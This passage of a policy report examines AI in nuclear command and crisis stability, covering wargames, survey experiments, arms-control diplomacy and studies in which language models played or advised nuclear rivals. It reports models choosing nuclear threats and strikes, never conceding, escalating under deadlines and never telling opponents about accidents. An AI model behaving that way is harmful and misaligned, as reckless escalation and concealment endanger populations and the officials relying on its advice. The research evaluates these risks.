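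Schneider and colleagues made the cyber threat stronger than usual because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely affected behaviour. They accept that a single attack could disable nuclear command only in a highly centralised system with very few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* likewise argues that a network's structure determines what a cyberattack can do to it. Routing everything through a few central points may create a reason for deliberate escalation, while a complex network shared with conventional forces makes inadvertent escalation more likely. If the same is true of AI, a rival's software would be more worrying to a state that depends on one command centre than to a state with several independent ones.

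### What if a computer controls the launch?

The survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond when they are certain that a rival has automated its nuclear weapons. The reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Similarly, a nuclear threat may be easier to believe if a computer will carry it out, because a president can change his mind, but a computer will not account for the consequences unless someone has programmed it to.

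In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All respondents first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. In one version of the threat, Putin would control the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

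The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British respondents. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also lowered support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia from 54 to 45 per cent. Respondents who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. In the AI group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the Putin group.

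An automated threat did not make respondents significantly more hostile to Russia or more supportive of military spending than a threat under Putin's control. The automated threat therefore probably raised support for spending mostly because it explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit threat alarmed people so much that automation could add little.

The second version, run with about 1,060 people in February 2024, no longer stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found automated threats more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

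In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament answered a shorter version. Each MP read the vague warning and both explicit threats, with the explicit threats in random order.

| MPs' answers | Vague warning | Putin decides | AI system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
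| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether Putin or the AI system would decide, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line if the AI system would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz were summarising all three experiments when they wrote in August 2026 that automated threats were more credible. The public did find them more credible than threats under human control, but it is not clear that the MPs did.

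Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that uncertainty may explain the MPs' answers. Two MPs might both put the chance of nuclear war at 40 per cent, but the one facing a computer might be much less sure of her estimate and back down to avoid the worst outcome. This would support the claim that ignorance about a rival's AI makes leaders cautious, but the survey did not ask how sure the MPs were of their estimates. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was automated, because such a threat would be unprecedented. This second explanation does not depend on uncertainty.

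The experiments varied who or what controlled the launch, but not how much respondents knew about Russia. In both explicit versions, respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, they also learned that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken such a threat, and leave the effect of uncertainty to future research. In a real crisis, this doubt would be hard to remove, since Russia could announce a system it had never built.

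### Exploratory games

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran for the US State Department. Officials and AI researchers advised a national leader in a crisis between four fictional countries. The players' own nuclear command relied more on AI as the exercise went on. At first, they considered adopting AI and how to respond if a rival did. Later, they had AI that merged intelligence from many sources, advised on decisions and helped choose targets.

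The players trusted human sources more than machines. Officials disliked systems they found hard to understand, while the AI researchers asked whether the systems in the exercise were technically realistic. A tool that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial than one for reducing civilian casualties, which caused little concern. Some players wanted to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how accurate it was, without relying on its advice.

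The players worried that the rival's AI would be more biased than their own and that the rival would skip testing to deploy it sooner. They seem to have expected the rival to rely on unfinished software that they would not have trusted themselves. These worries are evidence, though only from a discussion, that planners fill gaps in their knowledge with worst-case assumptions, which is the second step in the argument that ignorance leads to war. Some players also moved money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Some suggested telling the adversary that their own AI was still experimental, which would help only if the adversary believed them.

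The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* notes that the IST exercise was not specifically experimental. All the players played the rounds in the same order, so a change in their behaviour could have come from the new AI, the worsening crisis or what they had learned in earlier rounds. The exercise varied the technology, but all groups knew the same amount about the rival.

An earlier RAND report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes an exploratory wargame in which players commanded forces with widespread AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their forces to show resolve, which would work only if the opponent noticed the change and understood it. The game did not compare players who knew how the other side's machines worked with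 players who did not, and one game cannot show whether the same crisis would have escalated with slower machines. RAND's later exercises on AGI also made no such comparisons, since they gave every player the same scenario.

### What would a better experiment look like?

Small wargames are useful for finding considerations that researchers had not thought to ask about. A survey designer might not have predicted that uninformed players would see extra surveillance as both necessary and provocative, or that some would avoid cutting the rival's communications for fear of making its AI worse. Researchers can turn such remarks into questions for a larger test.

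That test would need many more independent decisions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 64 decisions in each group, or 256 across four groups (rival known to be behind, level or ahead, and rival unknown). If the players decided in teams of five, that would take 1,280 people, more than twice as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited. Their experiment had about 29 teams in each group, so it could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

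Surveys avoid this problem by asking individuals. With 400 people in each version, Schwartz and Horowitz's first experiment could detect an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. But respondents answer alone, without three hours of argument, and the MPs showed that people closer to power may react differently from the public. Language models can play the same crisis hundreds of times, but their choices are evidence about people only if the models behave as people do.

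A larger test could also ask players how likely they think an attack is and how sure they are, before they choose a response. In the example of A's president, doubt about the rival's AI could lead her to strike either because she thinks the danger is greater or because she becomes willing to act at a lower level of danger. The CSIS players rated the danger that their own response would cause nuclear escalation, not the likelihood of an attack. If uninformed players expected an attack no more often than informed ones but still responded more forcefully, the cause would probably be a greater fear of waiting. If they expected an attack more often, better information about the rival's intentions might help even if its software stayed secret.

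## How do language models behave in nuclear crises under deadlines?

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write reports. In one 2026 study, a model that was restrained in open-ended crises moved to nuclear strikes or threats against cities in every crisis that had a deadline. American military planners already use a language model, Anthropic's Claude, every day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. In the crisis over the strait, A's president may have to guess whether B's staff use such a model, which one they use, what it is advising B's president, and whether its advice changes when time is running out.

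### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347), and the other had stronger conventional forces.

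On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose what to say it would do (its signal) and what to actually do (its action). Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards, so a signal could affect a player's reputation but could not warn the opponent before it chose. The models rated each other's honesty by whether actions matched signals and whether the opponent carried out its threats.

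The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight of the options were concessions. Payne gave each option a score, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| Score | Option | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Return to start line | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum conventional effort | All-out conventional war |
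| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes, with a threat of strategic ones |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Prepare a strategic strike and offer a last chance |
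| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

### Signals, threats and strikes

Every game included nuclear signalling by at least one side, and 95 per cent included it by both. Payne also reports that 95 per cent of games reached tactical nuclear use and 76 per cent reached strategic nuclear threats. Computer Weekly mistakenly attributed Gemini's rate of tactical strikes to GPT-5.2. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but Payne's figure is 100 per cent.

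| Share of each model's games reaching | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The paper's category of "tactical use" covers every score from 450 up, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats. A model that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used nuclear weapons, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower than 95 per cent.

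GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war in two games (14 per cent), but did not choose it in either. It chose 725 on the escalation ladder in one game and 950 in the other, and the simulation then raised both to 1000, or all-out war. Payne had given every nuclear-level choice a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder, to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. These three cases are too few to support the comparison in the title of a critique of the accident rule, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, and the number of accidents depended on the odds Payne had set.

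No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest option any of them chose was to return to the start line, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

### What changed with a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

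| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's highest score in a game (median) | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini's average action | 183 | 180 |

In one deadline game, two countries competed for rare earth deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Its written reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous and the alternative as "certain strategic defeat". The model chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

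GPT-5.2 never went above 450 without a deadline and always peaked at 450 or higher with one. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, even in so few games. The deadline's effect on its wins is less certain, because it mostly faced Claude in the games without a deadline and mostly Gemini in the games with one. But against Claude alone, it went from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one.

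Deadlines barely changed the average actions of Claude and Gemini, but raised GPT-5.2's to about where the other two had been all along. So if A learned only that B consulted a language model, A would not know whether to expect a change as a deadline approached.

The deadline in these games was a last turn, and the models had no less time to work out that move than earlier ones. The games therefore resemble the situation of a president who fears that her chance to act will be gone tomorrow more than that of a president who has seven minutes to decide whether to launch.

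The rules also rewarded escalation at the end. The side that chose the higher step on the ladder generally gained territory, and the opponent could not retaliate after the last turn. GPT-5.2 may just have been playing the game well. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon in the last hour before a deadline would still face the consequences after the deadline passed.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that all options "must be considered" when a regime faced destruction, despite the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. But GPT-5.2 escalated in all four deadline scenarios, including the one about minerals. Payne also reports that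 in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, it held back even when it was told that survival required striking first. He gives no figures for those rounds, so an effect of deadlines is plausible but not settled. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

### How the models misread each other

The models' forecasts were usually fairly close. Claude's missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to forecast too little escalation and Gemini too much.

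Some of the worst mistakes came near a deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

In another game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger actions than it took, and Gemini forecast that it would stop at conventional war. This time GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose to carry it out, but an accident escalated the campaign to all-out war. Gemini could not see the announcement until it had made its own move, and GPT-5.2's earlier behavior gave it little reason to expect a threat that GPT-5.2 would carry out.

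A record of honesty could also mislead opponents. Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels, 70 per cent of the time, it did more than it had announced. Opponents failed to adjust, although they could see its recent choices. They rated Claude "highly credible" in about half of their assessments of whether its actions matched its signals.

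In these games, opponents often knew what a model had done but not how its behaviour would change. Similarly, if B had followed cautious advice from its software through several minor disputes, A might expect the same caution in a major one. B might be surprised too, if it had never tested the software with a deadline.

Accidents caused another kind of misreading, because only the side that had one knew it was an accident. There were 46 accidents across 18 games. The prompts suggested that this side consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did, and Payne found that opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This resembles the last step in the argument that ignorance leads to war, in which a rival sees an action but not the reason for it.

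### Asking models for advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had models recommend a course of action instead of playing a game. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country that needed advice and adding sentences to the scenarios. They gave each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

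In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force.

| Model | Recommended a nuclear threat | Recommended nuclear use | Gave the same answer all five times | Gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
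| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

The first two columns of percentages are shares of responses, and the last two are shares of prompts.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon in the benchmark, but it always reached 450 or higher in Payne's deadline games. The benchmark asked single questions, with no opponent to beat and no last turn. Neither result shows how the model would answer a general asking about a real crisis.

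Even a rival with an exact copy of a model could not fully predict its advice. Suppose the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when officials in B ask a particular question. An official who asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could take it to the president without mentioning the other four answers.

The models' advice also varied with the country asking for it. Across all eight models, 31 per cent of responses recommended nuclear threats or use for North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

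Added pressure had a smaller effect. When the researchers added statements to the prompt that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The researchers did not vary what a country knew about its rival's AI. None of the added statements set a deadline either, so the benchmark does not test Payne's result on deadlines.

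### How much do these simulations show?

Earlier work suggested that language models might escalate. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame in which all five models showed some form of escalation. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, though the game had no nuclear options. These models are now several generations old.

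A common objection to these games is that the models face no consequences. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. This is a good reason not to treat the games as forecasts of what human leaders would do. The objection is less convincing when the games are used to study the advice models might give, because a model advising a real government would not face the consequences either. The larger difference between the games and a real crisis is probably in what the model reads. The games give it a story with a winner, while government staff would give it intelligence reports and specific questions.

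The wording of the questions put to a model could matter a great deal. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) as finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and were surprised that the AI players avoided war for several turns. They say nobody yet knows what causes escalation in such games.

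Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive pattern of behavior whichever country it played, and that the models behaved very differently in the same scenarios. The prompts therefore probably don't explain the differences between models, but the prompts and rules could still have made all three more aggressive.

The models are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4 already had a successor when Payne published his results, and companies have since released more models. The exact percentages may therefore be a poor guide to current models. A government assessing its rival's software would have the same problem.

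No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised some form of human control. Their count includes Russia, whose position SIPRI considered unclear in 2025. Payne told Axios that nobody was "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models were already shaping strategists' discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

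The two 2026 studies are good evidence that advice can depend on which model an official asks and how, and that the same question can produce different answers. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of war, because no human decided whether to accept the advice. An official might reject a reckless recommendation, or accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. The studies also cannot show that models are more dangerous than people, since neither tested human leaders on the same questions.

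## Would telling each other more reduce the danger?

If ignorance about a rival's AI makes war more likely, governments could try telling each other more. In the CSIS wargame, players who knew how good the rival's AI was chose milder strikes late in the crisis. But a government that explains its AI may show a rival how to defeat it, or confirm the rival's fear of falling behind. By December 2026, most nuclear-armed states had promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control but had published very little about the software that supports those decisions.

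### What openness gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms agreements. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, but the same access can reveal where those forces are weak. If detecting cheating takes more access than a state can safely give, the two sides will not reach a deal even when both would gain from one. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of their cases, inspectors could find out whether the country still had banned weapons, but Saddam Hussein's government had reason to fear that the findings would also help its enemies plan an attack.

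Suppose State B, in the dispute over the strait, wants to convince State A that B's software cannot track A's mobile launchers. A would not believe a bare statement. Test results might persuade A, but they would also show which roads and forests hide a launcher from B's sensors, and A would send its launchers there. If the software does work, proving it would give A a reason to adopt launch on warning.

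Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) when states disclose secret military capabilities. Revealing one can help deter or pressure a rival, but it also lets the rival prepare a countermeasure. The choice depends on how easily the rival could respond and on whether the state has other ways to do the same job. A cyber tool that exploits one flaw in a rival's network is almost useless once the rival knows about the flaw, whereas software that speeds up staff paperwork works just as well after it is disclosed. States may therefore be most willing to disclose the kinds of AI that their rivals are least worried about.

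In the example of A's president, her threshold for striking first was 75 per cent if she knew B's AI was useless, 50 per cent if she knew it worked, and 60 per cent if she thought the two equally likely. Suppose her estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 75 per cent. Without disclosure, she strikes whenever it is above 60, which happens in 60 per cent of cases. If B proves the truth, she always strikes when the AI works and never when it does not, so she strikes in 50 per cent of cases overall. Disclosure therefore reduces the overall risk by only ten percentage points, and it increases the risk when the AI works.

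If B instead spoke up only when the truth was reassuring, A would start to treat silence from B as evidence that B's AI works. Suppose B proves that its AI is useless in half the cases where that is true, and otherwise says nothing. When B is silent, A's estimate of the chance that the AI works rises from one in two to two in three, and the president's threshold drops from 0.6 to about 0.56. Once some reassuring disclosures become normal, a state that keeps quiet for ordinary reasons of secrecy looks more threatening.

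### Can inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI?

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) two features that make a technology harder to control. If outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If it is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, that access exposes more secrets. Their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it has both features. Inspectors might have to examine algorithms, training data and how forces deploy the software, any of which could reveal military weaknesses or trade secrets.

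One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on common standards for military systems, such as separate hardware, special safety procedures or technical markers. Companies might join so that they could charge governments higher prices or keep access to valuable markets.

Markers would help states learn where a rival uses AI, but they would reveal much less about how well the software works or whether officers defer to it. A government that wanted to hide a model for finding submarines could also leave the marker out, so other states would still need a way to look for unmarked systems.

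In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes a broader conflict between reassurance and protection. A state can reassure a rival by sharing technology or by leaving itself open to punishment, but both make the state easier to attack. He thinks a state's reputation changes slowly and foreign audiences will seize on whatever fits their existing suspicions. If B published a truthful account of its warning software, A's analysts might spend their time looking for what B had left out. Some useful measures avoid this conflict. A state that makes its AI systems harder to disable, or gets better at identifying who attacked them, protects itself without giving its rival much new reason to fear it.

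### When knowing more makes a race worse

Two formal models of technology races examine the effect of information. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster that ruins everyone.

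The model gives the following results when there are two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning at full safety. If it cut its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 55 per cent, but one win in ten would end in disaster. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.49, so it stays at full safety.

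When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. Weak teams skimp on safety because they expect to be behind. The winner's average capability is 4/3, so its average safety level is 2/3.

When both teams know everything, the trailing team will take almost any risk to overtake, because it gets nothing by losing. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. The risk of disaster is 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2 and falls to zero once the lead reaches 1. The average risk over all possible leads is 42 per cent.

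Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. But when teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' can sometimes reduce the danger. If capability ranges only from 0 to 0.5, and losing to a safe rival is worth half as much as winning, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they know both. Knowing nothing is safest, at 50 per cent, but a real laboratory could hardly avoid learning something about its own work.

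Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examine this comparison in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, rivals who reveal their capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut corners. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually less dangerous than private knowledge, except when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory very likely. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

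In both models, safety precautions slow a team down, one team wins, and the danger comes from the winner's own technology. In a nuclear crisis, both governments may want neither side to act, and the danger comes largely from each side's fear of the other. A race is also more dangerous when the teams are evenly matched, whereas a first strike becomes less attractive when both sides have similar arsenals that can survive an attack. The models therefore do not show that A and B should keep their warning systems secret from each other.

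In the years before a crisis, militaries decide how much to test new software, and information about a rival can affect that decision. If one state learned that its rival would field an AI planning tool in six months, it might skip its own last round of tests. On this reasoning, the riskiest thing to disclose is how soon a new capability will be ready. Telling a rival that an officer must check every alert against another sensor gives it much less reason to hurry, although an attacker might find it useful to know how long the check takes.

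### What governments have said to each other

The agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024 remains the main statement on nuclear AI between two rivals. SIPRI notes that they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to consider the potential risks carefully. They did not say how either government would put human control into practice. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that nuclear-armed states had still held no sustained discussions on how to do so.

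Non-nuclear states then took up the issue at the United Nations. Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

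The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that affirm this and explain how it works. It also asks them to tell other states about these measures voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". The request is modest, and the exception would let a government withhold almost anything it considered sensitive. The resolution is also not legally binding.

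The nuclear states gave different reasons for not supporting the resolution. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly debated it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution ignored risks outside nuclear command, as well as differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose.

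The complaint about benefits has some basis, because the resolution mentions AI's potential to help verify disarmament but not to reduce false alarms. France and Britain both voted no even though the UN General Assembly cited their commitment to human control, so a no vote did not necessarily mean rejecting that principle. The governments that voted no probably cared as much about keeping control of the discussion as about the wording.

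The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The Assembly adopted the broader resolution by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution on nuclear command as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

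The Assembly put nuclear AI on its agenda again for 2026, but the major powers' positions had changed little by October. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States did not consider the UN the right place to discuss military superintelligence. India, which had abstained in 2025, told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Supporters of international rules plan to meet next at a summit on responsible military AI in Nairobi in April 2027.

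The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference was another possible forum, but it ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Even a successful conference would have reached only some of the relevant governments, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February.

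The most promising new channel is between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The announcement did not commit either side to discussing nuclear command, although Kimball had urged the two presidents to start talks on it at their summit.

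The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has involved more of the nuclear powers, though with a less definite purpose. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped fund UNIDIR's new centre on AI, peace and security. In October the centre was about to launch a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, but said it was hard to tell how close the world was to machines acting outside human control and that UNIDIR wanted to resolve that uncertainty.

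On 4 December, 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of weapons and warned about AI in early warning as well as in command (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The appeal may add to public pressure, but it gave nuclear rivals no new information about each other's AI.

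### What could a rival learn and check?

Governments and researchers have proposed several confidence-building measures, which are information exchanges, agreed rules or communication channels meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other, without limiting weapons. They differ in whether they would reduce uncertainty about where a rival uses AI, how well that AI works, how much authority it has, or what it will soon be able to do.

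| Measure | Unknown it would reduce | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | How much authority the AI has | No |
| Agreed definitions | How much authority the AI has | Only that both sides use the same terms |
| Notification of AI in warning systems | Where the rival uses AI, and how well it works if the notice includes test results | Barely |
| Incident rules | None directly | Yes, for visible ships and aircraft |
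| Hotlines | Any of the four, if officials answer honestly | Not during a fast crisis |
| Longer decision time | None directly | For some weapons |

Little of this would tell A what B's AI will be able to do in two years. Regular talks between engineers might narrow the range of guesses, but the race models give some reason for caution about exchanging schedules. Mueller's simpler suggestion is that whichever country is ahead avoid exaggerating what its future AI will do, though he admits that companies seeking investment have an incentive to exaggerate.

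A pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control is easy to make, but a rival cannot verify it. It can still help a little, since in Baliga and Sjöström's model even unverifiable messages can calm rivals who mostly want peace. SIPRI quotes experts who think such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules. Officials from some non-nuclear states object because they fear that endorsing human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States left the principle out of the updated 2023 declaration on military AI, for which it was seeking other countries' support, because of objections to it.

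SIPRI also suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban would need to cover platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because otherwise a state could call a nuclear-capable drone conventional. Inspectors might be able to check whether a drone carried a warhead, but it would be much harder to find out what its software could do without an operator.

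Two governments could turn a general promise into a specific procedure, such as a rule that no alert from an AI model reaches the leader until an officer has compared it with data from a separate sensor. Each government could then ask the other about the procedure and look for signs of it in exercises, though it could not watch the officer at work. SIPRI recommends discussing human control for particular nuclear functions, separately from the talks on autonomous weapons.

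Those talks show how slow the work could be. States have been discussing human control of conventional autonomous weapons since 2014. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November 2026 again ended without binding rules. About 100 countries wanted regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The participants agreed only to further talks over the next two years.

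**Notification of AI in warning systems.** Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations and on what they have done to limit the risks, with independent audits of their practices. This would tell rivals more than any pledge could. It would also raise the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an auditor who learns when a warning system fails also learns how to fool it.

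The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches. Each side could compare a notice with what its own satellites and radars detected. If one side gave notice that it had installed a new AI model for missile warning, the other would have no observations of its own to compare the notice with.

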